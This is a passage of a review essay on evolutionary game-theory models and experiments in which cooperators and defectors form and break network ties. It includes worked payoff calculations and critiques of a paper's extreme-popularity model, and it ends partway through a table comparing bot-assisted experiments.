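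This result relies on simulations. Russell and colleagues prove that a stable long-run pattern exists only when the random changes are very large. The required variance is at least 400 times what they used in one of their main simulations, and with that much noise players would move over the whole range from defection to cooperation almost at random.

### What happens to the person who is left

When a tie breaks in Pacheco and colleagues' model, both players have one fewer partner. If defectors always find new partners, breaking ties with them reduces their earnings less, and how defectors treat each other starts to matter.

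Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2010), in *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks*, keep the total number of ties constant. Each tie breaks with a probability that depends on the pair. One of the two players, picked at random, then gets a random new partner, while the other gets none. Because new partners are random, any advantage that cooperators have must come from how ties break, as in the experiment by Melamed, Simpson and Harrell. Wu and colleagues again find a coordination game, provided that ties change fast enough and that ties between a cooperator and a defector break sufficiently more easily than ties between cooperators.

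Differences in how easily ties break have a larger effect here than in Pacheco and colleagues' model. In a large population, a broken tie almost never re-forms between the same two people, so the cross-tie ratio, q, is the breaking probability for two cooperators divided by that for a mixed pair. If mixed ties break nine times as often, q is about 0.11, compared with 0.375 in the earlier example, where the difference in breaking rates was similar.

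Wu and colleagues also find that cooperation does better when ties between defectors break easily. They call this counter-intuitive, because breaking those ties frees defectors to look for cooperators to exploit. They suggest that it helps cooperation by making some players much better connected than others. A simpler explanation may be that it reduces defectors' income in versions of the prisoner's dilemma where two defectors earn something from each other, as they did in most of Wang and colleagues' games.

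Kun, Boza and Scheuring (2010), in *Cooperators Unite! Assortative linking promotes cooperation particularly for medium sized associations*, simulated whether a single cooperator could take over a population of 100 players. When only cooperators could leave defectors, leaving helped cooperation spread, even if the new partner was random, but when defectors could also leave defectors, the cooperator's chances of taking over fell as players became more selective.

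Two better ways of finding partners restored the benefit. In one, the new partner chose which of their own partners to give up in exchange. In the other, players looked for new partners among the partners of people who had cooperated with them. Breaking ties selectively was therefore enough only while defectors tolerated each other, and after that cooperators also needed new ties to form somewhat selectively.

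In Kun and colleagues' model, players swap partners, so everyone keeps the same number. This probably explains why their results conflict with Wu and colleagues'. Leaving another defector improves a defector's prospects if he always gets a replacement, but it can hurt him if he may end up with fewer ties.

The most recent analysis, *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), models players who learn from experience how often to cooperate. Each player always has exactly one partner, so a lost partner is immediately replaced. If pairs always stay together, or always split up, everyone learns to defect. Keeping a partner doesn't produce cooperation by itself, because players don't respond to what their partner did before.

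Cooperation can increase if pairs stay together only when both cooperate. When games last two rounds, cooperation increases just as much if pairs stay together only when both defect. Under the second rule, a player with a defecting partner can get a new partner by cooperating, while two defectors must stay together.

For two rounds, the average gain from cooperating is bV − 2c, where V is the variance across players in how often they cooperate. Cooperating in the first round costs c and improves the expected partner in the second, which is worth bV. Cooperating in the second round costs another c and brings no benefit, because the game is over. V can't exceed 1/4, because these frequencies lie between 0 and 1, so b must be more than 8c for the gain to be positive. Russell and colleagues state the condition as b > 4c, which is too weak by their own formula. The requirement is less strict in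 longer games.

In Pacheco and colleagues' 2006 coordination game, cooperating becomes more rewarding relative to defecting as more people cooperate. In the present model, by contrast, the advantage of cooperating disappears as players become alike, because a new partner is then no better or worse than the old one. If b is 10c and nearly all players either almost always cooperate or almost always defect, cooperating is advantageous only when cooperators make up between about 28 and 72% of the population. Above that range, a defector who loses one cooperative partner can expect to be given another.

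## The extreme case: befriend every cooperator and drop every defector

When ties to defectors merely break sooner than other ties, cooperation needs a large enough benefit and often a head start. Bara and colleagues use their extreme popularity rule to study what happens when everybody avoids defectors as strictly as possible. In the 20-person example they use throughout, cooperators end up with more than twice as many ties as defectors, but the defectors earn more.

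### Where the rule comes from

Bara and colleagues cite three studies from 2011 and 2012, by Rand, Wang and Bravo and their respective colleagues, as evidence that cooperators are popular. They present their rule as the extreme limit of these findings, but none of the three studies found anything so strict. In the study by Wang and colleagues, for example, cooperators accepted about 40% of defectors' proposals.

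Bara and colleagues state that cooperators have a higher degree and cite only Bravo and colleagues for this. In that study, simulated agents received their new partners at random, so the result can't show that people seek cooperators out, although Bara and colleagues list it among experimental results.

A limiting case can be useful without being realistic. But the evidence doesn't support their claim that in most realistic settings cooperators are "universally popular" and others avoid defectors.

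### One coin toss per pair

At each step, the model draws two players at random and randomly picks one of them to be the chooser. If the other player cooperates, the chooser creates a tie between them, unless they already have one. If the other player defects, the chooser cuts any existing tie. The other player has no say in either case. Rand and colleagues' experiment used nearly the same procedure, except that people decided for themselves instead of following a fixed rule.

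Two cooperators become tied the first time the computer draws them and stay tied, because either of them would choose the tie. Two defectors lose any tie they have and never form another. In a mixed pair, the coin toss decides who chooses. The cooperator cuts any tie, while the defector creates or keeps one, so after every draw the pair is tied with probability one half, whether or not it was tied before.

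The long-run probabilities are therefore 1 for two cooperators, 1/2 for a mixed pair and 0 for two defectors. Bara and colleagues get the same result from an equation. Let s be 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, and let a be the probability that players i and j are tied. If one unit of time is the period in which each pair comes up once on average, then

da/dt = (sᵢ + sⱼ)/2 − a

The probability stops changing when a = (sᵢ + sⱼ)/2, which gives the three values above. Any initial difference from these values shrinks in proportion to e^(−t). Twenty players form 190 pairs, so a simulation of 950 steps lasts five units of time. If nobody changes strategy, less than 1% of the difference is left at the end, so the starting network has little effect on the final one.

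The cross-tie ratio q is one half because cooperators never choose a defector, while defectors, who take half of the turns, choose a cooperator whenever they can. These two extremes work against each other. Wang and colleagues' defectors were much less persistent and seldom approached cooperators.

### More ties and lower earnings

In the main example, 15 of the 20 players cooperate, b is 100 and c is 50. Once the ties have settled, a cooperator is tied to all 14 other cooperators and on average to half of the five defectors, which makes 16.5 ties. A defector is tied to half of the 15 cooperators and to no defectors, which makes 7.5.

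The cooperator gains 50 from each of the 14 cooperators, or 700 in all, and loses 50 to each of 2.5 defectors, which leaves 575. The defector receives 100 from each of 7.5 cooperators and loses nothing, so it earns 750. Bara and colleagues give formulas for the number of ties and for the average payoff of the whole group, which is 618.75 here. They don't work out what each type earns in the settled network, so a reader could easily miss that the more popular players earn less.

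A single cooperator would also earn more by switching to defection. After the ties settled again, that player would have seven cooperating partners and earn 700 instead of 575. A defector who switched to cooperation would earn 650 instead of 750.

The same calculation works for any group. With N players, of whom C cooperate, cooperators earn more than defectors only if

b(C − 1) − c(N + C − 2)/2 > bC/2

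The left side is what a cooperator receives from the other cooperators, minus the cost of serving every partner. The right side is what a defector receives. Rearranging gives

b/c > (N + C − 2)/(C − 2)

With 15 cooperators among 20 players, cooperators earn more than defectors only if b is more than 33/13 (about 2.54) times c. With 19 cooperators, b must still be more than 2.18 times c. The required ratio approaches 2 in large groups where nearly everyone cooperates, but always stays above 2. So when b is twice c, as in this example and in Rand and colleagues' experiment, cooperators earn less than defectors however many cooperators there are. If b were three times c, cooperators would earn more once there were at least 13 of them.

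The average payoff, which Bara and colleagues plot in all their main results, doesn't show this. Each tie a cooperator has adds 50 to the group's total, whether or not the recipient ever gives anything back, because the cooperator pays 50 and the recipient gets 100. The average therefore rises with the number of ties cooperators have, including ties on which they lose.

### If cooperators can refuse

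Now suppose that a tie needs the consent of both players. Everyone still wants ties to cooperators and nobody wants ties to defectors, but a defector can no longer create one alone. The table compares the two versions for the same 20 players. (The separate earnings, and everything in the second column, follow from the rules but are not in the article.)

| | One player can create a tie | Both must agree |
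|---|---|---|
| Ties per cooperator | 16.5 | 14 |
| Ties per defector | 7.5 | 0 |
| Earnings of each cooperator | 575 | 700 |
| Earnings of each defector | 750 | 0 |
| Average earnings of the group | 618.75 | 525 |

When ties require consent, each cooperator has fewer ties but earns more, and defectors earn nothing. Cooperators do better than defectors whenever b exceeds c and there are at least two cooperators. Yet the group's average payoff falls because defectors no longer receive anything, so judging by that average would favor the version in which defectors exploit cooperators.

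A model that assumes everyone prefers cooperators must also specify who can create a tie, because that determines whether cooperators or defectors win. Rand and colleagues' experiment differs from Wang and colleagues' on this point.

Many real situations probably lie between the two. Suppose that when a defector gets a turn with an unattached cooperator, a tie results with probability p. This p could be below one because some defectors don't ask or because some cooperators refuse. Cooperators still cut every defector on their own turns. A missing mixed tie then forms in a share p/2 of draws and an existing one breaks in half of them, so in the long run

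q = p/(1 + p)

If p is 1, q is one half, as in extreme popularity. If p is 0, no mixed ties survive. If defectors always asked and cooperators accepted 40% of the time, q would be 0.29. Converting an acceptance rate into a value of q therefore requires knowing how often defectors ask and how often cooperators drop them.

For b = 2c, the next table shows how many cooperators are needed at each value of q before they earn more than defectors. We worked out these figures from the general threshold for Pacheco and colleagues' model, and they aren't in Bara and colleagues' article either.

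| Cross-tie ratio (q) | Share that must cooperate in a large population | Cooperators needed in a group of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than 0% | 2 |
| 0.1 | More than 11% | 4 |
| 0.4 | More than 67% | 16 |
| 0.5 | No share is enough | No number is enough |

The threshold rises slowly at first and then steeply. At the bottom of the table, a difference of 0.1 determines whether cooperators can ever earn more than defectors. Extreme popularity falls exactly at the point where they no longer can, but this is a coincidence of combining a fair coin with b = 2c.

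### A core of cooperators

If nobody changes strategy, the network always takes the same shape. It has all 105 possible ties between cooperators, about half of the 75 possible ties between cooperators and defectors, and none of the ten possible ties between defectors. Bara and colleagues describe this as a core of cooperators with a periphery of defectors.

The core is permanent once it has formed, but the ties to the periphery keep changing. Whenever the computer draws a mixed pair, there is an even chance that it adds a missing tie or removes an existing one, so a tie changes about once every five steps. The figure of 618.75 is an average over these changes. No single network can produce it, because that would require 37.5 mixed ties.

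Bara and colleagues also find a core and periphery in Pacheco and colleagues' model, where ties form and break at fixed rates. They get this result by assuming that cooperators almost never leave each other and that ties between defectors break much faster than they form. These assumptions don't determine how many of the possible ties between cooperators and defectors exist, which could be anything from none to all.

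A core-periphery structure therefore doesn't show which type is better off. If there are no ties between cooperators and defectors, the cooperators in the example earn 700 and the defectors nothing. If all of those ties exist, cooperators earn 450 and defectors 1,500. Both networks have a dense core of cooperators and no ties between defectors. An observer who found this structure in a real group would still have to count the ties between core and periphery to tell which type was doing better.

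Bara and colleagues overgeneralize when they also write that any of their rules for changing ties will eventually lead to this shape, provided some cooperators remain. If all ties in Pacheco and colleagues' model formed and broke at the same rates, defectors would be as well connected as cooperators. Bara and colleagues' third rule imposes a sequence of networks from outside, and those networks could have any shape.

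### When players can change strategy

Bara and colleagues then let players switch between cooperating and defecting, and combine extreme popularity with three strategy-update rules.

Under the first rule, imitate-payoff, the computer picks an existing tie and one of its two players at random. That player copies the other if the other has earned more. Under the second, conditional cooperation, players ignore payoffs and switch when enough of their neighbours behave differently from them. Under the third, pairwise comparison, a player's chance of copying a neighbour rises smoothly with the difference in payoffs, averaged over the neighbours who behave differently.

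For each combination, they vary how quickly ties change relative to strategies. Under imitate-payoff, a ratio of 10 means that the computer draws ten pairs whose tie may change for every chance to copy somebody. At a ratio of zero, the network is fixed. At very high ratios, strategies hardly change.

Bara and colleagues also use several starting networks, always with 15 cooperators. In one, each pair of players has a 20% chance of being tied. In another, everyone is tied to everyone. A third consists of two dense communities with few ties between them. Two others come from a growth process that gives a few players many ties; the cooperators are placed at random in one and in the best-connected positions in the other. In the last, which they call artificial, the cooperators are all tied to one another and the five defectors have no ties.

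| Strategy-update rule | Most starting networks | Clique of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a partner who earns more | Mass defection below a ratio of about 10, some cooperation above it | Least cooperation at middling ratios |
| Defect if more than 20% of neighbours do | Heavy defection at low ratios, more cooperation at high ones | Mass cooperation over part of the range |
| Defect only if a majority of neighbours do | Cooperation grows at every ratio | Cooperation grows at every ratio |
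| Pairwise comparison | Cooperation grows at every ratio | Lowest average payoff of all the starting networks |

The rule for ties is the same in every row, so extreme popularity by itself doesn't determine whether people cooperate. Without random changes of strategy, each population can settle only into full cooperation with a complete network or full defection with an empty one.

### A threshold that depends on when the run ends

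The earnings worked out above suggest that partner choice does not protect cooperation at any speed, although the first row looks like evidence that it does above a critical speed. With b = 2c, defectors in the settled network earn more than cooperators whatever the number of each, so players who copy higher earners should eventually drift towards defection. Updating ties faster can't change this, because it only brings the network closer to its settled state.

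The gap is wider among players who compare themselves with each other, because only tied players do so. In the settled network with 15 cooperators, a defector tied to a given cooperator has eight cooperating partners on average, and that cooperator has three defecting partners. The defector earns 800 and the cooperator earns 550. Allowing for chance variation in ties, the defector earns more in about 88% of such pairs and the cooperator in about 8%.

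A high ratio merely gives players fewer chances to act on this. A run of 950 steps contains 950 chances to copy somebody when the ratio is 1, 95 when it is 10, and nine or ten when it is 100. Cooperators can't disappear in the last case, since there are 15 of them.

We can estimate roughly where the apparent threshold should be. In a settled network with C cooperators, a share (20 − C)/19 of the ties are mixed, and the cooperator is the one who may copy half the time. If the defector always earned more, each chance to copy would turn a cooperator into a defector with probability (20 − C)/38. The expected waits from 15 cooperators down to none add up to about 56 chances, and a run has that many if the ratio is below about 17. Cooperators sometimes earn more and the ties need time to settle, so the real threshold should be somewhat lower, close to the value of 10 in the simulations.

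If the runs were ten times as long, the threshold ratio should therefore be roughly ten times as high. Bara and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold disappears "given infinite time" and that the effect of speed is largely a by-product of finite games. In their shorter 2023 summary, they leave out this caveat and, for games in which strategies can change, report only the imitate-payoff results, which makes the threshold look more fundamental than it is.

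Bara and colleagues say they replicate the experimental finding that people cooperate more when ties change faster, but their simulations reproduce only the direction of the effect, not the speeds at which people cooperated. By their conversion, Rand and colleagues' quick condition, in which 30% of pairs came up each round, corresponds to a ratio of 0.3. Counting chances directly gives a ratio nearer 3, since 57 pairs came up for every 20 decisions to cooperate or defect. Both ratios are well below 10, in the range where the imitate-payoff model predicts mass defection.

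A possible reason is that people don't just copy whoever earns more. Jordan and colleagues found signs that defectors in the quick condition started cooperating to attract partners. Players in the model don't look ahead like this.

### When the starting network matters

Speed has a more lasting effect when the cooperators begin as a clique. At first the defectors have no ties, so nobody can copy them. A defector who forms a tie with one cooperator earns 100, while that cooperator earns 650. If the defector compares himself with his new partner, he starts cooperating.

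A defector does better as he gains more ties. Let d be the average number of defecting partners per cooperator. With 15 cooperators and five defectors, each defector has an average of 3d cooperating partners and earns 300d, while a cooperator earns an average of 700 − 50d. The two earnings are equal at d = 2, when each defector has an average of six cooperating partners. By Bara and colleagues' formula for how ties build up, d reaches 2 after about 306 steps.

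The outcome therefore depends on how many chances to copy come up in the first 306 steps. At a ratio of 1 there are about 306, and the cooperators can convert the defectors as they arrive. At a ratio of 10 there are only about 31, so more defectors last until they earn more than the cooperators, who then copy them. At a ratio of 100 there are about three, and few players of either type change before the run stops. Cooperation is lowest in the middle of the range, a pattern Bara and colleagues call a reverse Goldilocks zone.

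The recovery at high ratios is the only part of the result that comes from stopping the run. With unlimited time, Bara and colleagues expect cooperation when the network is nearly static and defection when ties change fast. That would be a real threshold, but faster ties would hurt cooperation instead of helping it.

Conditional cooperation shows the influence of the starting network more clearly. In one version, a cooperator defects if more than 20% of neighbours do, and a defector cooperates if more than 80% of neighbours do. If everyone starts tied to everyone, 26% of a cooperator's neighbours defect, just above the first threshold, and 79% of a defector's neighbours cooperate, just below the second. Every cooperator who gets a chance to switch will therefore defect, and no defector will cooperate.

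Once the ties have settled under extreme popularity, only about 15% of an average cooperator's neighbours defect, and all of a defector's neighbours cooperate. Every defector who gets a chance to switch then starts cooperating. A cooperator who gets a chance starts defecting only if tied to at least four of the five defectors, as about 19% of cooperators are at any moment. If each player had one chance, all five defectors would start cooperating and about three cooperators would start defecting.

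So the same players with the same thresholds can end up at opposite extremes, depending on whether strategies or ties change first, and this isn't because the run was stopped too early. Bara and colleagues expect longer runs of this version to produce mass cooperation from the clique and mass defection from the more realistic networks. The effect of speed casts doubt on this. If strategies change slowly enough, the ties settle first, and they settle into the same network wherever the players started. The long-run outcome should then be the same too, and the figures above suggest that it would be cooperation.

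The cooperators' positions also matter. In the networks where a few players have many ties, some cooperation survived at every ratio if the cooperators held the best-connected positions, but not if they held random ones. A well-connected cooperator has many neighbours and so counts towards many players' shares. Bara and colleagues suggest this could have policy implications, but they tested it with only 20 simulated players, and the contrast appeared under one of the rules.

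Changing just the threshold at which cooperators defect can outweigh all of this. When they defected only if most of their neighbours did, cooperation grew from every starting network. People seem closer to this version, since Shirado and colleagues' cooperators became more likely to defect than to cooperate only when more than about 58% of their neighbours defected.

With responses like these, nearly everyone in the extreme popularity model should end up cooperating, mainly because all of a defector's neighbours are cooperators. In Shirado and colleagues' experiment, only about 48% were. The extreme rule removes every tie between defectors. Those ties don't affect the payoff thresholds, but they help to keep defectors defecting when players follow their neighbours.

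### A cost that defectors should not pay

The last row of the table is the most puzzling. Cooperation grows under pairwise comparison, although players still tend to copy higher earners and defectors should earn more. Bara and colleagues intend the rule to be more lenient than imitate-payoff, so that a player might copy a friend who earns slightly less. A player i copies player j with probability

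1/(1 + e^(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

where π is a player's payoff and β sets how strongly payoffs count.

They set β to 1. With b = 100 and c = 50, all payoffs are multiples of 50, so the smallest nonzero difference between payoffs is 50. The chance of copying someone who earns 50 less is about e^(−50), which is effectively zero. In practice, players copy anyone who earns more and nobody who earns less, as under imitate-payoff. The two rules should therefore give similar results, but one leads to mass defection and the other to mass cooperation.

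They differ in who gets to compare. Under pairwise comparison, the computer first picks a player rather than a tie. In the settled network, a defector can compare himself only with cooperators, while just 15% of a cooperator's neighbours are defectors. Bara and colleagues attribute the result to this kind of peer pressure on defectors. This pressure helps cooperation, but apparently not enough. If each player in the settled network with 15 cooperators had one chance to switch, on average about two cooperators would start defecting and only 0.8 defectors would start cooperating.

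A likelier explanation is a slip in the mathematics. At the start of the article, Bara and colleagues define payoffs correctly, so that only cooperators pay c for each neighbour. When they later rewrite the difference between two players' payoffs for the pairwise comparison rule, it becomes

πⱼ − πᵢ = Σ (b·sₗ − c)(aⱼₗ − aᵢₗ)

where the sum runs over every player l, and aⱼₗ is 1 if players j and l are tied and 0 if not. This subtracts c for each of a player's ties whether or not that player cooperates. A defector with 7.5 cooperating partners would then earn 375 instead of 750, which is less than a cooperator's 575.

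If the simulations used this equation, cooperation would thrive because cooperators would earn more than defectors. In the settled network of 20 players, this would be true whenever there were more than 11 cooperators, and every run started with 15.

Two remarks in the article fit this explanation. Bara and colleagues suspect that the initial number of cooperators is vital under this rule. It would be if cooperators had to number more than 11 to earn more, but with the correct payoffs and b = 2c there is no such threshold. They also say that a lower β would mean less cooperation. With the correct payoffs it seems likely to mean more, because a very low β makes players copy each other regardless of earnings, and defectors have far more cooperators to copy than cooperators have defectors.

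These are only indications, and someone would have to check the simulation code to be sure. The article does use the correct payoffs in one place under the same rule, when it explains why the clique does badly. There, Bara and colleagues give a cooperator's payoff as 50(C − 1 − d) and a defector's as 100Cd/(N − C). With their numbers, the defector's lead is

300d − (700 − 50d) = 350(d − 2)

but the article prints 200(d − 2). This second slip is harmless. The lead is zero at d = 2 either way, and with a factor of 200 or 350 the chance of copying jumps from almost zero to almost one around that point.

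The factor of 200 may still be a clue, though it could be a coincidence. If defectors paid 50 for each tie, they would earn 150d, and their lead would be 200d − 700, which contains the printed 200 but reaches zero at d = 3.5 instead of 2. Both slips also appear in the preprint by Bara and colleagues, so the journal didn't introduce them in typesetting.

Until someone reruns the simulations with the correct payoffs, the pairwise comparison results are weak evidence that extreme popularity promotes cooperation. The imitate-payoff results don't depend on the faulty equation, and they match the prediction based on earnings. If one person alone can create a tie and b is only twice c, defectors earn more even under the strictest preference for cooperators.

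## What changes when defectors are not shut out

Under the extreme popularity rule, people cut their ties to defectors whenever they can, no matter how many others cooperate. Other models and experiments relax this rule. In some, nobody can cut a tie, and in others, people become less selective as cooperation spreads. In one, a computer program is designed to keep defectors connected to cooperators.

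### Well-connected cooperators in a fixed network

In *Evolution of cooperation in networks with well-connected cooperators*, Brask and Brask (2024) simulated networks in which cooperators started with more ties than defectors and the ties never changed. Cooperators therefore couldn't drop defectors, and a cooperator who began to defect kept every tie.

Each simulation had 1,000 players with an average of ten ties, and half of them cooperated at the start. Two cooperators earned 1 each from their tie, a defector earned T from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. T ranged from 1 to 2. After each round, every player looked at one random neighbour and might copy that neighbour's strategy if the neighbour had earned more in total. Brask and Brask ran each version 50 times, for 10,000 rounds.

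They placed the cooperators at random, gave them a better chance of getting positions with many ties, or put them all in the better-connected half of the network. They also compared Poisson networks, where most players have close to ten ties, with scale-free networks, where most have fewer than ten and a handful have very many.

In scale-free networks, cooperation did better at every value of T when cooperators started with more ties, and a partial advantage helped about as much as a complete one. In standard Poisson networks, neither advantage made a noticeable difference.

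An earlier version of the paper, Brask and Brask (2019), *Connected cooperators and Trojan horses*, explains why extra ties may not be enough. In this game, a cooperator earns more than a defector only with more than T times as many cooperating neighbours. The table shows roughly how many ties each type had at the start. (These averages follow from the placement rules and are not in either version of the paper.)

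| Average ties at the start | Poisson network | Scale-free network |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators more likely to get well-connected positions | Cooperators 10.7, defectors 9.3 | Cooperators 12.8, defectors 7.2 |
| Cooperators in all the best-connected positions | Cooperators 12.5, defectors 7.5 | Cooperators 14.5, defectors 5.5 |

When T is 2, only the cooperators in the bottom right cell have enough of an advantage to earn more on average than defectors. But the averages can't be the whole explanation, because 12.5 against 7.5 made no difference in one network while 12.8 against 7.2 helped in the other. The few players with very many ties probably matter too. A well-connected cooperator earns more when its neighbours copy it, because they become cooperators, whereas a well-connected defector that is copied loses the cooperators it was earning from.

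Having more ties helped cooperators but did not guarantee their survival. Brask and Brask show one run, on a scale-free network with T = 2 and a partial advantage, in which cooperation fell from one half to nearly zero.

The donation game is even harder on cooperators, because they also lose points to each defecting neighbour. With b = 100 and c = 50, even the cooperators in the bottom right cell would initially earn about 325 points a round, compared with 400 for the defectors.

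### Defectors inside the clusters

Brask and Brask also rewired the networks so that players with similar numbers of ties were mostly tied to each other. In the rewired Poisson networks, putting all the cooperators in the best-connected positions greatly helped cooperation. On average, more than about 20% of players were still cooperating at the end, whatever the value of T.

The rewiring created clusters with few ties between them. Defection spread quickly through one cluster and then stalled, sometimes for thousands of rounds, before reaching the next. A defector who can reach only one cooperator in the next cluster earns at most 2. A cooperator there with five cooperating neighbours earns 5, so the cooperator has no reason to copy the defector.

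This protection disappeared when cooperators were only more likely to get the well-connected positions. Brask and Brask attribute this to "Trojan horses", defectors who start inside the cooperators' clusters and don't need to cross from one cluster to another.

However, they don't show how few Trojan horses are needed. Under their placement rule, about 41% of the players in the better-connected half of a Poisson network would be defectors, compared with 50% under random placement. Since defection spreads quickly within a cluster, a single defector might well be enough, but testing that would require adding defectors one at a time.

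### 1,229 students who could not change partners

In these simulations, well-connected cooperators influence others by earning a lot and being copied. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested whether people on large fixed networks behave this way. They recruited 1,229 students from 42 Spanish high schools and placed 625 on a network where everyone had four neighbours and 604 on one where students had between two and 16. The payoffs had the same form as in Brask and Brask's simulations, with T about 1.4, and each student made one choice that applied to all neighbours.

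Cooperation among the students fell from about 60% to about 30% over 51 rounds, in almost the same way on both networks. Earlier simulations had predicted high cooperation, especially where some players had many more ties than others. Students with more neighbours were not clearly more or less cooperative than others, but very few students had many neighbours, so the estimates for them are imprecise.

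The students didn't seem to copy high earners, since differences in payoffs did not predict what anyone did next. Those who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated too. Those who had just defected responded little to their neighbours or, if anything, cooperated less when more neighbours cooperated.

But Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues showed the students payoffs per tie, to hide how many neighbours anyone had, rather than the total payoffs that matter in Brask and Brask's model. A cooperator with 16 neighbours, ten of them cooperators, earned 70 points in total but only 4.4 per tie, while a defector with two cooperating neighbours earned 20 in total and 10 per tie. Someone who copied the higher displayed figure would have copied the defector. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an uneven network doesn't raise cooperation by itself,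 but weaker evidence about what people would do if they could see who earned the most overall.

The experimenters also did not give cooperators the best-connected positions, so they did not test Brask and Brask's main prediction. A cooperator with many ties might still help by setting an example to many neighbours, even if none of them cares about earnings.

Any benefit from an uneven network may also depend on its ties staying fixed. In simulations reported in *Network Fluctuations Hinder Cooperation in Evolutionary Games* (Antonioni and Tomassini, 2011), cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma vanished from scale-free networks when ties changed at random as often as players revised their strategies.

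### Newcomers who copy success

People can also form ties without judging anyone's conduct. *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks* (Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues, 2011) models a network in which, at each step, a random person leaves and a newcomer joins. The newcomer picks a role model, favouring people with high payoffs in the donation game, and nearly always copies that person's strategy. In the main example, with 100 people and a benefit three times the cost of donating, the newcomer forms a tie with the role model with probability 0.6 and with each of the role model's partners with probability 0.85. Nobody cuts a tie because a partner defects, and newcomers are as likely to pick a defector as a cooperator with the same payoff.

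The population alternates between long periods of cooperation and short periods of defection. Cooperators build a dense, prosperous network. A defector arrives, others copy it, and the network breaks up after defectors take over. A few cooperators then form a cluster and rebuild the network.

Dense networks are vulnerable because a defector's advantage over a cooperator grows with the number of cooperating partners each has. If b is 3 and c is 1, a cooperator with 20 cooperating partners earns 40 and a defector with 20 earns 60. Under Cavaliere and colleagues' formula, newcomers are then 22% more likely to pick the defector as a role model. With five partners each, they are only 5% more likely to pick the defector.

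Once everyone defects, everyone earns nothing, so newcomers no longer favour people with many ties as role models. A newcomer then copies about 85% of an average person's ties and sometimes adds one to the role model, while each person who leaves loses all of theirs. The average therefore falls to just under four ties per person.

If newcomers copy each of the role model's ties with probability 0.6 instead of 0.85, cooperation is much more stable, but people live in small separate groups and earn little. Average earnings are highest near the point where the population switches between cooperation and defection most often.

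Cavaliere and colleagues also derive a condition for cooperators to be more common than defectors in the long run. It applies to large populations in which payoffs only slightly affect who becomes a role model and newcomers rarely change strategy. If ν is the population size multiplied by the chance that a newcomer fails to copy a given tie, the condition is

b/c > (3 + 3ν + ν²) / (2ν + ν²)

With 100 people, the ratio must exceed about 1.07 if newcomers copy 85% of ties and 2.33 if they copy 99%. So cooperators can be the majority most of the time without anyone avoiding defectors, as long as newcomers don't copy so many ties that the population becomes one dense network. But the condition describes only an average over time, so a population that meets it can still collapse repeatedly.

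The model also produces a link between cooperation and number of ties that has nothing to do with a preference for cooperators. People have more ties in periods when most of them cooperate. A researcher who compared many communities at one moment would find that people in the cooperative ones had more ties, and might wrongly conclude that people prefer cooperators.

There may be some warning before a collapse. In later simulations, Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2016, *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks*) found that a single defector's strategy took longer to disappear as the risk of collapse rose.

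### When cooperation makes people less careful

In Cavaliere and colleagues' model, the rules for making ties never change. In Akçay's *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks* (2018), they evolve. A newborn always forms a tie with its parent. It also forms a tie with each of the parent's partners with one probability, and with each other member of the group with another, usually much lower, probability. Newborns inherit both probabilities from their parents, with small random changes. A cooperator reduces its own payoff by a fixed amount to provide a fixed total benefit, which its partners share equally.

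Cooperation evolves when newborns form few random ties, because cooperators' children then mostly have other cooperators as partners. But once most individuals cooperate, a tie to almost anyone is beneficial, so those who form more random ties have more offspring. Random ties then become common, which exposes cooperators to more defectors, and cooperation collapses.

Making ties costly can prevent this. Suppose each cooperator provides a benefit of 2, split equally among its partners, and each tie costs 0.4. A newborn gains by linking to a cooperator who already has three partners, since its share would be 0.5, but loses by linking to one who already has five, since its share would be 0.33. Ties therefore stop being worthwhile at around four per individual, and the network stays sparse.

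However, linking can use up most of what cooperation provides. If everyone cooperates, each individual receives 2 on average, regardless of the number of ties. With four ties each, linking takes away 1.6 and helping takes away another 0.5 in Akçay's simulations, which leaves everyone slightly worse off than if nobody had ties or helped anyone. These round figures are only an illustration, but Akçay did find that average fitness could be lower in a more cooperative population. Raising the benefit could also reduce cooperation, because it made further ties worthwhile again.

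The rescue fails in the donation game, where a cooperator pays a cost for each partner and gives that partner a benefit. A tie between two cooperators is worth the same however many other partners they have. If that value exceeds the cost of a tie, individuals keep adding ties until cooperation collapses. Akçay's model gives every tie the same cost, but costs that rise with each further tie, as in the experiment in Seoul, might limit the number of ties even in the donation game.

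### Would people stop avoiding defectors?

Individuals in Akçay's model cannot tell cooperators from defectors. The model therefore shows how they come to form ties indiscriminately, but not how they would lose a preference for cooperators. Akçay expects that preference to erode too. The 2006 models assume that ties to defectors always break sooner than ties to cooperators, but in a highly cooperative population there would be little need to drop defectors sooner.

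When there are few defectors, avoiding them adds little to a cooperator's payoff. If avoiding them takes any effort, people will eventually stop doing it, and the cross-tie ratio will rise. If b is twice c, cooperators can no longer earn more than defectors once that ratio reaches one half.

Whether cooperation collapses depends on how quickly people become selective again. In an evolutionary model, selectiveness has to spread over generations, and Akçay cites earlier work in which it survived only if mutation or immigration kept supplying defectors. People can adjust within minutes, as Wang and colleagues' players did when a bad partner greatly reduced their payoff. But cooperation still collapsed in those games, so even a quick reaction may come too late if everyone is already tied to everyone else.

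### Bots that introduce people or separate them

In all these models, letting defectors keep their ties seems risky. Results are less consistent in experiments where software suggests ties to real players.

In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) had groups of 16 people play the donation game for 30 rounds. As in Rand and colleagues' experiment, the ties that could change were chosen at random, but only 5% of pairs were chosen each round. In most conditions, each person also had a tie to one bot, a simple program that always cooperated. Some bots offered their human neighbour a chance to cut a tie to a defector. Others offered the neighbour a new tie to a cooperator, whether or not the neighbour cooperated. A third set chose the other person in the tie at random.

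McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, used a "social planner", a program that could see the whole network and suggest making or breaking particular ties. Players could accept or refuse its suggestions. They trained the planner by trial and error on simulated players, whose behaviour they had fitted to data from real ones, and then tested it on 13 groups of 16 people, who played 15 rounds. Other groups had a planner that followed a fixed rule based on Shirado and Christakis's approach, first separating defectors from cooperators and then connecting cooperators with each other.

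| Share of people cooperating | Shirado and Christakis, first and last rounds | McKee and colleagues, last round |
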